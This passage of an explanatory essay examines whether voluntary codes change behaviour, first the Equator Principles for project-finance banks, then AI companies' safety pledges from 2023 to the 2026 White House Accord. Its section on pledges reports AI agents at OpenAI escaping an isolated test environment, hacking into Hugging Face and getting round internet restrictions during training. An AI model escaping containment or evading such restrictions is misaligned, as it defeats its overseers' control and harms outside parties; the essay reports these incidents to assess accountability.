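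Few banks have set up their own complaint procedures. BankTrack found a human rights grievance mechanism at six of 50 banks in 2024, up from two in 2022, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BankTrack launches Users’ Guide to banks’ human rights complaints channels*. Accountability Console's *Commercial Banks* reports that National Australia Bank has had a grievance mechanism since at least 2019, Deutsche Bank has a complaint office, and the Japanese banks MUFG, SMBC and Mizuho subscribe to a shared body.

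### The demand for a central mechanism

In 2019, 79 organisations asked the signatories for a "central and independent accountability mechanism", in a letter excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *79 organisations call on Equator Principles Association to develop a grievance mechanism*. They relied on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The Association left such a mechanism out of EP4 but asked a working group to consider it.

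In a 2022 webinar, the Equator Principles Association's chair, Amit Puri of Standard Chartered, rejected the idea of a common complaint mechanism. Brightwell and colleagues quote him as saying that barely two international banks had a mechanism of their own, and that getting 134 members to vote for a common one would be extremely difficult. That October the Association published guidance on project-level mechanisms instead. In November it disputed BankTrack's claim that the Guiding Principles required an initiative-level mechanism.

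BankTrack took the matter to the UN human rights system in April 2023. On 28 June 2024, the UN Working Group on business and human rights and the Special Rapporteur on the right to development wrote to the chief executive of Equator Principles Limited. According to BankTrack's *UN experts warn banking sector’s Equator Principles on lack of accountability* (2024), they expressed concern about the refusal to establish a central mechanism and said this refusal could hinder communities seeking redress.

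The chief executive, Max Griffin, replied in July that the planned review of the Principles might cover some of the points and that members would have to vote on any change. The Steering Committee offered nothing more in its letter of 30 September and maintained that the group was already meeting its obligations.

The Guiding Principles are less strict than BankTrack's wording suggests. Under them, industry initiatives should ensure that effective grievance mechanisms are available, but the official commentary allows individual members, the initiative, or both to provide them. The signatories could therefore have argued that each bank should run its own. Puri's remark weakens that defence, because a central mechanism is more necessary if hardly any banks have one. The project-level mechanisms do not fill the gap either, since a company has no authority to judge its lender. The UN experts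 have the stronger argument, though their letter is not binding.

### The Papua LNG complaint

BankTrack opened its own complaints channel for the Principles in June 2023. The channel received its first formal complaint in December 2025, according to Market Forces' *NGOs submit first formal Equator Principles complaint against MUFG and potential financiers*. The complaint concerned Papua LNG, a US$10 billion gas project in Papua New Guinea led by TotalEnergies. The project could affect about 12,700 people, most of them indigenous.

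The six groups that complained alleged breaches of six of the ten Principles. They had found no plain-language material explaining the project's risks to local people, many of whom cannot read well, and argued that consent could not be informed without it. TotalEnergies responded in January 2026, citing a 2025 human rights assessment among other things. The Jubilee Australia Research Centre, one of the complainants, objected that the company had not published the assessment.

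The complainants asked Equator Principles Limited to investigate and the banks to delay any financing decision until the investigation was finished. They also wanted MUFG to take no part in handling the complaint, because it was the project's reported financial adviser and led the group's work on training. A representative of the Principles replied that they could not handle complaints linked to financial services, according to BankTrack's *Equator Principles' failure to consider Papua LNG complaint reinforces need for accountability* (2026). The only step the organisation disclosed was forwarding the complaint to "the respective EPFI", which the complainants took to mean MUFG.

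By June 2026, 27 of the 127 signatories had ruled out direct financing for the project, 14 of them after the complaint (BankTrack, *Papua LNG*, 2026). BankTrack credits the complaint with spurring these banks to act. The complainants did write to individual signatories. Hawkes (2025), for example, asked Canada's export credit agency whether it was involved in the project or had policies that would exclude it.

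Some of the later refusals may have made a difference. ING and Standard Bank were not on the complainants' list in December, and both have financed gas export projects elsewhere. But the new names also include Senegal's BNDE and Banco de Bogotá, which were unlikely to lend to a gas project in Papua New Guinea anyway. Other banks may have only stated an existing policy. Several of the largest potential lenders, including BNP Paribas and Crédit Agricole, had ruled out the project before the complaint.

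### What a complaint body could do without power over banks

A central body could be useful without the power to punish banks. Suppose the company building the hypothetical dam never provides the replacement fields, and the banks let the deadline pass. The farmers could ask the body to examine how the banks had applied the Principles. It could request the consultant's report and the banks' reasons for waiving the deadline, offer mediation, and publish its findings. If several complaints concerned the same bank, it could recommend an early Independent Review.

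The body could not force the banks to declare a default or pay compensation, but it would make breaches more likely to come to light. Its findings would carry more weight than an NGO's because it would have seen the file. Competition law should be a manageable obstacle, since judging how one bank handled a past loan does not require other banks to refuse a customer.

Other obstacles are more serious. Banks owe their clients confidentiality, so the body might see very little unless loan contracts allowed banks to share documents with it. Banks would also worry that claimants could use adverse findings in court. An office under the Steering Committee would not be independent of the banks it was judging, and the present secretariat is too small for the work. A weak body might do harm if banks could cite it as proof of accountability without it resolving any complaints. The OECD mediation over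 the Vietnamese coal plant produced little more than a repeated promise.

Brightwell and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot for willing banks. That would avoid a vote of all the members, but the volunteers would probably be the banks that needed it least. They also propose that loan contracts give lenders and affected communities the right to take the developer to arbitration. This would let the farmers enforce the promise of new fields themselves. But a developer could avoid the clause by borrowing outside the group, and the clause would not cover breaches by the banks.

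### NGO pressure as a substitute for regulation

Since the campaigns that preceded the Principles, NGOs have helped to bring about a series of rule changes.

| NGO demand or campaign | What followed | What the signatories did not accept |
|---|---|---|
| More disclosure and action against free riders, from 2004 | Annual reports (2006), delisting for missing reports (2010), project names (2013) | Delisting for financing a project in breach |
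| Protests over Dakota Access, 2016 to 2017 | An end to the exemption for Designated Countries; evaluation of consultation with indigenous peoples everywhere | An end to the Designated Country distinction |
| BankTrack's searchable database of named projects, from 2020 | A database on the official website (2021) | Publication of names without the client's consent |
| A central complaint mechanism, from 2019 | Guidance on project-level mechanisms (2022) | A central mechanism |
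| An end to finance for new fossil fuel projects, from 2017 | Climate risk assessments in EP4; guidance that recognises projects' own risk to the climate (2023) | Any ban on a sector |

A campaign did not necessarily cause the changes that followed it. The evidence that a campaign caused a change is strongest for Dakota Access, because the signatories removed the exemption that had applied to the pipeline and cited stakeholders' concerns. It is weaker for the climate assessments, which follow the categories of an international framework for financial disclosure that many banks were adopting anyway.

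The signatories have agreed to require more paperwork from clients and to publish more about their own activity, but they have consistently refused to let outsiders rule on a bank's conduct or to ban any type of project. Campaigners can embarrass a bank that resists but cannot demand its files or order it to stop lending.

NGOs also check few projects against the Principles. BankTrack lists compliance reports on four individual projects: a coal plant in Bangladesh, another in Indonesia, the Trans-Adriatic gas pipeline and the East African oil pipeline. Signatories report well over a thousand transactions a year, and nearly all the underlying projects go ahead without such a check. BankTrack's 2020 study found the least evidence of consultation and grievance mechanisms at hydropower projects, including some so obscure that they had no website.

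## Whether signing changed what banks finance

NGO campaigns have helped change the rules that signatories follow, but a rule helps the people near a project only if it changes a loan. Testing for that effect means asking whether the bank would have financed the same project on the same terms if it had not signed.

A bank's compliance record does not show whether signing changed its lending. A bank that had always demanded proper resettlement plans would comply fully after signing the Equator Principles, without having changed anything. If another bank used to lend without any plan and now accepts mediocre ones, it is in breach even though signing has improved its lending.

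Signing the Equator Principles could affect which projects a bank finances, what conditions it attaches to the money, and how much harm the projects do to people and nature. Testing for each effect requires different evidence.

| Possible effect | Example from the hypothetical dam | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which projects get money | No lender accepts the resettlement plan, so the company does not build the dam | Lists of refused projects, and whether other lenders financed them |
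| The conditions | The company must find replacement fields before it receives the first payment | Loan contracts from signatories and from other banks |
| Harm on the ground | The displaced farmers harvest as much as they did before | Surveys or satellite images from before and after construction |

Signing can change a bank's lending without helping the people affected by a project. If a signatory refuses to finance a dam and a bank with weaker standards finances it instead, local farmers are left worse off.

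### Which banks join

Banks that sign may have differed from other banks before signing, a problem economists call selection. If careful banks are more likely to sign, signatories' loans will look better than other banks' loans even if signing has no effect.

*Banking on the Equator* (Scholtens and Dam, 2007) found that signatories were significantly larger than other banks and had different social, ethical and environmental policies. In a Dutch-language article, Scholtens compares signatories with more than fifty other institutions active in project finance. The signatories did better on environmental policy, codes of ethics and human rights, while their profits were much the same. The better policies could be a result of signing or a reason for it, and comparing the two groups does not show which.

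Scholtens and Dam conclude that banks use adoption to signal responsible conduct. Abhijeet Deshpande, in *Equator Principles: Do they make business sense?*, quotes them as denying that adoption is "merely window dressing", because it has some costs and many project finance banks do not adopt. But outsiders learn little from adoption if a careless bank can easily afford it too. According to Contreras, Bos and Kleimeier, Scholtens and Dam also showed that hiring specialists and reviewing a project cost a tiny fraction of the fee a bank earns for advising on it.

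*Self-regulation in sustainable finance* (Contreras, Bos and Kleimeier, 2019) studied 761 banks that acted as lead arrangers on 3,845 project loans between 2003 and 2014. Sixty of them, or 8 per cent, joined the Equator Principles. The study used a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor speeds up or slows down joining and can include banks that never joined. Each of the 18,729 observations was a pair of banks that had lent together, in a given year.

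They found that pressure from business partners made banks more likely to join. When a signatory arranged a large share of its loans with a particular bank, that bank was about a third more likely to join than one facing the least pressure. One reason may be that a signatory has to do the environmental review alone if its partner hasn't joined, and would like to share the work.

Banks that arranged a large share of their own loans with one signatory were less likely to join. Their rate was about 30 per cent over twelve years, compared with 65 per cent for banks that spread their loans among many partners. (These rates are far above 8 per cent because busy lenders appear in many pairs.) Contreras and colleagues suggest that dependent banks learn the rules through joint loans and stay out so they can also finance projects that break them. But the result was similar when the main partner was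 not a signatory, so the pattern may arise mostly because small lenders have few partners and seldom join.

Campaigns also had an effect. A bank with an average market share was 67 per cent more likely to join if BankTrack had listed one of its deals as controversial in the previous year. The effect was smaller for bigger banks and, based on the study's coefficients, disappeared at a market share of about 1.6 per cent, roughly three times the average. The measure relies on BankTrack's lists, so it would not capture the Rainforest Action Network's earlier campaign against Citigroup.

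These findings mean that simple comparisons can make signing look either worse or better than it is. In 42 per cent of the observations on signatories, the bank had financed a controversial deal in the previous year, compared with 19 per cent for other banks. This gap does not show that signing makes banks worse, because signatories also arranged about twice as many loans and so had more chances to finance a controversial one. A bank that signs under pressure from a campaign may also become more careful because of the campaign, in which case only comparing its loans before and after signing would overstate the effect of signing.

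### What a sound comparison needs

A better study would follow signatories and similar non-signatories over the same period. The figures in this table are invented and show the share of project loans with a proper resettlement plan.

| | Before signing | After signing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks that signed | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| Similar banks that did not | 40% | 55% | +15 points |

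The signatories improved by 20 percentage points, but the other banks improved by 15 without signing, perhaps because host countries had tightened their laws. Subtracting the second change from the first, a method called difference-in-differences, gives an estimated effect of 5 points. Comparing the two groups only in the later period would show a gap of 25 points, but 20 of those points existed before anyone signed. The method assumes that, without signing, the signatories would have improved at the same rate as the other banks. If campaigners were already pushing them to improve faster, 5 points is an overestimate.

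Difference-in-differences can also show an improvement when projects have only moved between banks. Suppose each group of banks finances 100 projects, and 60 of the signatories' projects and 40 of the other banks' have proper plans. After signing, the signatories refuse 20 projects with weak plans, and the other banks finance all 20 unchanged. The signatories' share of projects with proper plans rises from 60 to 75 per cent (60 of 80), and the other banks' share falls from 40 to 33 per cent (40 of 120). The method then gives an effect of about 22 percentage points, although no project has changed.

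Joint lending causes the opposite error, making the Principles' effect look smaller than it is. Loans that other banks share with signatories also have to meet the Principles, so subtracting the other banks' improvement may remove part of the Principles' effect.

Public data rarely allow even this imperfect comparison. Signatories report on their deals only after they have signed, so the reports don't cover their earlier lending, and non-signatories don't file them. The reports also leave out refusals, loan conditions and many project names.

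Comparable banks that did not sign are also hard to find. *The Equator Principles* (Weber and Acheta, 2016), a working paper for a UN Environment Programme inquiry, lists the 25 biggest arrangers of project loans in 2012. Twenty were signatories. The other five were all Asian banks, three of them Indian, so comparing signatories with non-signatories among the biggest lenders would partly measure the difference between Indian and European banking.

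The cost thresholds in the Principles could help researchers avoid some of these problems. A researcher could compare projects costing US$10 million to US$50 million, which the 2006 revision brought under the Principles, with larger ones, before and after the change. The same banks would be on both sides of the comparison, so their general character would matter less. The researcher would still need to know the loan conditions.

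### What bank staff reported

Weber and Acheta interviewed representatives of six signatories and one NGO in depth, asking 14 questions about how banks applied the Principles and what effect the Principles had. The banks' main reasons for joining were reputation, risk management and help in complying with regulations. None of the bank representatives said that their bank had changed how it assessed projects after signing. Weber and Acheta concluded that similar guidelines had been best practice anyway, and that the Principles did not seem to have led banks to reject or modify projects.

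This evidence counts against a large effect, partly because bank staff had little reason to play down the value of something their employers advertise. But they may have had a reason to deny any change, since admitting one would imply the bank had once been careless. Six banks is also a small sample, and someone interviewed in 2014 may not have known how the bank assessed dams in 2002.

The answers also don't show where the best practice came from. O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer describe how assessing environmental and social risk became part of ordinary credit analysis in project finance. A bank that signed in 2010 might already have learned this practice from signatories it lent with. Signing would then have changed little at the bank, even though the Principles had already changed how it worked.

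Weber and Acheta also compared the publications of 80 signatories with seven of the group's reporting criteria. Only two banks met all seven, though 85 per cent met at least four. Banks that had been members longer reported better, which could mean that banks learn to report better as members. But larger banks also reported better, and Weber and Acheta tested size and length of membership separately, so the link with length of membership could reflect large banks having joined early.

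### Share prices and lending volumes

Some researchers have looked for an effect in share prices using event studies, which compare a company's share price around an announcement with the price expected from general market movements. If investors thought a bank would lose valuable business by signing the Principles, its shares should have fallen when it signed. Scholtens and Dam found that shareholders did not react negatively.

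This result has several possible explanations. Investors may have expected the bank to carry on as before, thought that a better reputation would make up for lost deals, or ignored the news because project finance is a small part of a large bank's business. Share prices also don't measure effects on the projects themselves, such as changes to a resettlement plan.

*Environmental risk management and financial performance in the banking industry* also examines banks' business, using an event study and a two-stage selection model. The model first estimates how likely a bank is to join, then adjusts for this when estimating the effect of joining. Adoption was associated with increases in funding activity and in the share of income from interest in developed countries, and with decreases in both in developing countries.

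Lending could have decreased because strict conditions drove clients in poorer countries to other lenders. It could also have decreased because banks there joined when their business was already weakening, unless the first stage accounted for this. Even if the Principles did reduce lending, one cannot tell from the figures whether the lost projects were harmful or whether another bank financed them.

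### Loan prices and covenants

Loan contracts provide more direct evidence. *Does it pay to be Green?* (Power and Tandja-M., 2025) used international loan data and found that borrowers whose banks had adopted the Principles paid lower spreads, the part of the interest rate that a bank charges above a benchmark. The paper argues that a company can signal its own environmental commitment by dealing with such a bank.

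If signing causes the lower spreads, borrowers have a financial reason to accept a signatory's conditions, and other lenders will find it harder to undercut signatories. But spreads may be lower because careful companies, which would be safer borrowers anywhere, prefer signatories. A lower interest rate also doesn't show that a company treats local people any better.

*The Economic Consequences of Firms' Commitment to ESG Practices*, a working paper by Amiram, Gavious and colleagues, comes closer to the comparison in the invented table. It covers four of the largest US banks, which signed at different times: Citi in June 2003, Bank of America in April 2004, Wells Fargo in July 2005 and JPMorgan in December 2006. For each signing date, it uses loans from 2001 to 2007 to match those from the bank that had just signed with those from banks that signed later or never signed, and then compares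 the changes in the two groups.

After a bank signed the Principles, its borrowers paid lower spreads than expected from the comparison group. Its contracts were more likely to include environmental covenants, and the covenants were longer, with more duties to report on environmental matters, submit to audits and clean up pollution. For example, Bank of America's contract with NCI Building Systems had only limited environmental terms before the bank signed the Principles, and a later contract added duties to disclose and to act.

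Amiram and colleagues also found that banks and borrowers were more likely to renegotiate or end loans with environmental covenants. They take this as a sign that lenders enforce the covenants. The borrowers' environmental performance also improved. Selection does not easily explain the price result, because the result held for companies that borrowed from the same bank before and after the bank signed. Spreads at the two groups of banks had also moved in parallel before the signatures.

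This is good evidence that something changed at these four banks, but the study mostly covers commercial loans to companies, and the Principles then applied only to project finance. Amiram and colleagues argue that banks applied their new expertise to other loans, and that spreads fell more at lenders with project finance experience. Citi's environmental policy supports this account, since it covered corporate loans above US$50 million and Citi said it derived the policy largely from the Principles.

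Only four banks in the study signed, so any other event at one of them could strongly affect the result. Citi had called a truce with the Rainforest Action Network less than two months before it signed, so changes in its contracts after June 2003 could stem from the campaign, the signature or both. A covenant on cleaning up a factory site in the United States is also weak evidence of whether a dam company abroad found fields for displaced farmers.

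### Refused borrowers and harm on the ground

Evidence from climate pledges shows that a bank's promise can affect who gets credit. In *Carbon Emissions and the Bank Lending Channel*, Kacperczyk and Peydró (2024) found that after banks made climate commitments, companies with high emissions that had previously taken syndicated loans from those banks received less credit. Kacperczyk and Peydró attribute this to the banks' willingness to lend, and both loan prices and loan volumes support that explanation. Banks without such pledges have also reduced the emissions linked to their lending, so the overall effect of pledges is less clear.

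The Equator Principles would probably have a weaker effect of this kind because they exclude no sector, while a climate commitment can lead a bank to avoid a whole class of borrowers. The Principles' main effect, if any, should be on how companies build dams and mines.

In 2019, Contreras and colleagues wrote that no study had shown whether, or how far, the Principles had advanced sustainable development. BankTrack looks for breaches at projects that signatories finance, but its studies cannot show what signing changed without a comparison to similar projects financed by other banks. Weber and Acheta noted in 2016 that no research had examined the Principles' impact from the viewpoint of affected communities.

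Ray (2018) used satellite imagery to measure deforestation in a study of infrastructure and the safeguards that development banks and Andean countries apply. A similar study of the Principles could track tree cover around dams for several years before and after construction, comparing dams that signatories financed with similar dams that they did not. The images would not depend on what the banks or companies chose to publish.

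A researcher using satellite images would still need to know where each dam was and who had financed it, and signatories withhold many project names. If they are more likely to withhold the names of damaging projects, the named projects will make the Principles look more effective than they are. Satellite images also can't show whether anyone consulted the villagers or paid them for their land.

### The spread to other codes and to law

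Even if signing changed little at the banks that signed, the Principles may have helped spread the IFC's standards through the rest of finance. This effect is hard to separate from the IFC's own influence. The IFC requires its clients to meet the standards, so some borrowers would have had to apply them whether or not their commercial lenders had signed.

Export credit agencies face a similar overlap. Denmark's EKF and UK Export Finance have adopted the Principles, and the OECD separately recommends that its members' agencies measure projects against World Bank or IFC standards. An agency that follows this recommendation already does much of what the Principles require, so signing probably changes less at that agency than at a commercial bank with no such rules.

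The Equator Principles' influence on other voluntary codes is easier to trace. In January 2017 the UN launched the Principles for Positive Impact Finance, which aim to direct money towards the UN's development goals. Contreras and colleagues describe this code as heavily inspired by the Equator Principles. Nine of its 19 founding institutions had also adopted the Equator Principles. This overlap makes direct influence likely, but it does not show that the newer code changed any loans.

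The Poseidon Principles, which ship-finance banks launched in 2019, are also a voluntary code for one kind of lending. But their signatories publish a yearly score that compares the emissions of the ships they finance with a climate target. Readers can follow this result over time, which the Equator Principles' reports do not allow. A better score still would not prove that the code caused the improvement, because a bank can improve its score by selling off the loans it made to the dirtiest ships.

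Some governments have also written environmental expectations for banks into their rules. In its 2012 Green Credit Guidelines, China told banks to commit publicly to following international practice in projects abroad. The Sustainable Banking Network's *Global Progress Report* (2019) covers policy and industry initiatives across emerging markets. Regulators may have learned from the banks' experience with the Principles, but the IFC also promotes its standards directly to regulators.

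The Principles could have delayed laws as well as inspired them. Contreras and colleagues point out that signatories have a strong incentive to make a voluntary code work, because its failure could lead to costly compulsory rules. If a government decided not to regulate project lending because of the code, villagers may have missed out on legal rights. The spread of the IFC's standards would not make up for that where nobody enforced them.

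### Lending by the banks that left

The four banks that Amiram and colleagues studied are the same four that had left the group by March 2024. Their departure offers another way to test whether membership gave their borrowers stricter covenants, because if it did, the covenants might weaken after the banks left. The loans in Amiram and colleagues' study stop in 2007 and those in Contreras and colleagues' stop in 2014, so neither study can show what the banks did after leaving. The banks promised to keep similar standards, but the promises don't show whether they have.

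Contreras and colleagues took their loan data from DealScan, a commercial database that covers banks inside and outside the group. Researchers could use it to check, without the banks' help, whether the four banks have arranged more loans for mines or pipelines since leaving than banks that stayed, such as Barclays and HSBC. The conditions of those loans would be harder to learn because project companies seldom publish their contracts.

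The timing of the exits would also make their effect hard to isolate. Large projects take years to arrange, so a loan that closed in late 2024 may have gone through environmental review while the bank was still a signatory. All four banks left at about the same time, during a wider retreat from environmental commitments in the United States. If their lending became less careful, the same political pressure could have caused both the exits and the change.

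If a bank's lending stays the same after it leaves the Equator Principles, membership may never have had an effect, or the effect may have outlasted membership. For example, a bank that hired specialists and rewrote its contracts after signing in 2003 can keep the specialists and the new contracts when it leaves. A researcher would need to know how the bank lent before it joined to distinguish between these explanations.

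## What AI companies have signed and whether they complied

Like the banks that signed the Equator Principles, companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI systems) have made voluntary pledges since 2023, usually at a government's invitation. There are three main ones.

| Pledge | Who signed | What they owe | To whom | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | 16 companies by July 2024 | Tests before release, protection against theft, public reports on models | The US government | Nobody |
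| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | 20 companies | Risk thresholds, a published safety framework, no deployment of a model whose risks stay above the thresholds | The governments behind the Seoul summit | Nobody |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | Six companies | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | The US president, who also signed | An auditor or evaluator that the company picks |

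### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals the weights has the model. The other commitments covered rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labels for AI-generated sound and images, public reports on what models can and can't do, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

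Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the wording left companies a lot of room. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4, so it did not cover a new model that only matched its rivals. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Companies also committed "generally" to "empowering trust and safety teams", but the text did not define "empowering".

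The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The White House created no way to monitor compliance and did not ask for progress reports.

### How 16 companies scored

To try to fill that gap, Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words, and looked for evidence in documents that each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest.

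The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. The other ten scored 53 per cent or less. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent, but the individual scores it describes are too low to produce that average.) Eleven companies scored zero, and only Anthropic had documented a programme to detect threats from insiders. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

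The highest average, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but it overstates the companies' performance. Half of them made no models that generate sound or images, so they automatically received four of the 30 points. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 per cent.

All of these scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reports, so a company could have had excellent security and scored zero because it didn't disclose it. Companies can reasonably keep secret how they protect model weights. But eight companies also scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws, where secrecy is a poor excuse because the rewards only work if people know about them.

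Wang and colleagues scored generously in other ways, giving companies credit for a helpful step even if they also did something that worked against it. For example, Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study also can't show whether signing changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. They also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored much higher than other companies. This is nearly the same comparison, because the Forum's six members were all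 among the first seven signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent.

### Thresholds and safety frameworks after Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more specific. Each signatory promised to decide in advance which risks were intolerable and what it would do if a model posed them. Twenty companies have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and the Chinese companies MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai.

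Suppose a company publishes a safety framework with this threshold: none of its models may be able to guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. The framework also lists the tests the company will run and the safeguards it will add if a model fails them. The company then finds that a new model can give this guidance, so it adds filters that block the relevant answers and tests the model again. If the filters keep failing and no other safeguard works, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

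Holden Karnofsky, who has written on how to design such policies, calls promises of this form "if-then commitments". He argues that people who disagree about whether a danger is close can still agree on what to do if it arrives. He also thinks voluntary commitments can serve as prototypes for regulation.

A company that promises not to deploy also chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges whether the filters are good enough. It can comply by setting a threshold that no model will reach for years, or by deciding that weak filters suffice. Jonas Schuett, who studies how AI companies govern themselves, has warned that the high cost of pausing development gives them a strong incentive to comply superficially.

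*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework, including all three Chinese companies. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, 19 months after the summit. Writing a framework costs a company far less than delaying a model, and anyone can check whether the framework exists. If 40 per cent of signatories didn't keep this part of the pledge, there is little reason to assume that signatories kept the parts outsiders can't see.

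The count of twelve published frameworks does not measure their quality or whether the companies followed them. Researchers at Oxford found that the frameworks increasingly share a structure but often differ in how specific they are. At least one company has clearly acted on its framework. In May 2025 Anthropic could not clearly rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached one of its framework's thresholds. It released the model with the stronger protections the framework prescribed for that level, including better security for the weights.

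Zhang and colleagues report that 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed Chinese industry alliance in December 2024, and that five others signed an updated version in July 2025. The signatories promised to assess models before releasing them. The consultancy Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it hasn't published the results.

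### Promises that became expensive

It is easy to promise to stop at a threshold that is far away. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to do when stopping would mean giving something up.

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy committed the company to pause development of a model if safety measures were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic cited collective action problems, meaning that a company that pauses alone falls behind competitors that don't. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

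A serious argument for the change is that if Anthropic paused and a less careful company built an equally dangerous model three months later, the public would be no safer, and a relatively careful company would have lost influence over the industry. But every other company can use the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. A pledge to pause is also only useful when a company would rather continue, and an exception for competition removes the pledge in most of those cases. The policy director of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and helped develop the original policy, was concerned that without fixed thresholds the risk could rise gradually in a "frog-boiling effect".

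Anthropic made the change openly and could replace the old policy without breaking it. The new policy is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's Seoul pledge not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the thresholds, because the pledge contains no exception for a company whose competitors are ahead. But since Anthropic sets its own thresholds, an outsider would struggle to prove a breach.

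OpenAI's decisions later that year went the other way. In July 2026 its AI agents, models that can carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September another agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then announced that it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with outside tools, according to the Press Trust of India report *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

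The shelved release is close to what the Seoul pledge calls for, because OpenAI tested the model, found the risk too high and withheld it. The pause in training is a weaker example, since it followed incidents that the safeguards should have prevented. Neither shows that the pledge caused OpenAI to act. After the Hugging Face incident, another escape could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new laws, so a company that had signed nothing would have had the same reasons to stop. OpenAI also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

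### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives, representing Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, signed a one-page accord at the White House. The White House has since listed SpaceX in place of xAI. Others attended but did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and two Palantir executives, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. All three companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

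The Accord asks each company for four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
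4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The four layers require companies to have procedures. Unlike the Seoul pledge, they set no level of danger at which a company must stop. They go further on checking, since neither of the earlier pledges included an outside auditor. But the government has not appointed a common auditor, and there is no agreed method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and the four layers give the public no right to read the findings.

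The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the text also states that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

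The Accord originally had no deadlines either. Officials and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will implement the internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The dates make the Accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, because whether a company has an auditor by the deadline is a yes-or-no question. How good the auditor is will depend on who it is and what it is allowed to see.

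### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Before the Accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had made a stronger promise about outside evaluation than the Accord contains. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, with the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access" to internal systems.

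An embedded evaluator works in the company's offices and on its computers for weeks or months, and can look at the training data, read the logs and ask an engineer why an alarm did not go off. An ordinary outside tester usually receives a finished model and has to rely on the company's account of how it trained and monitored the model.

More than 100 researchers and other specialists soon set out in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) what such an arrangement would need to be credible. Under their conditions, the company must not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the evaluator's findings. The evaluator must have full editorial control and disclose its methods and how much access it had. The company should also embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their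 disagreements.

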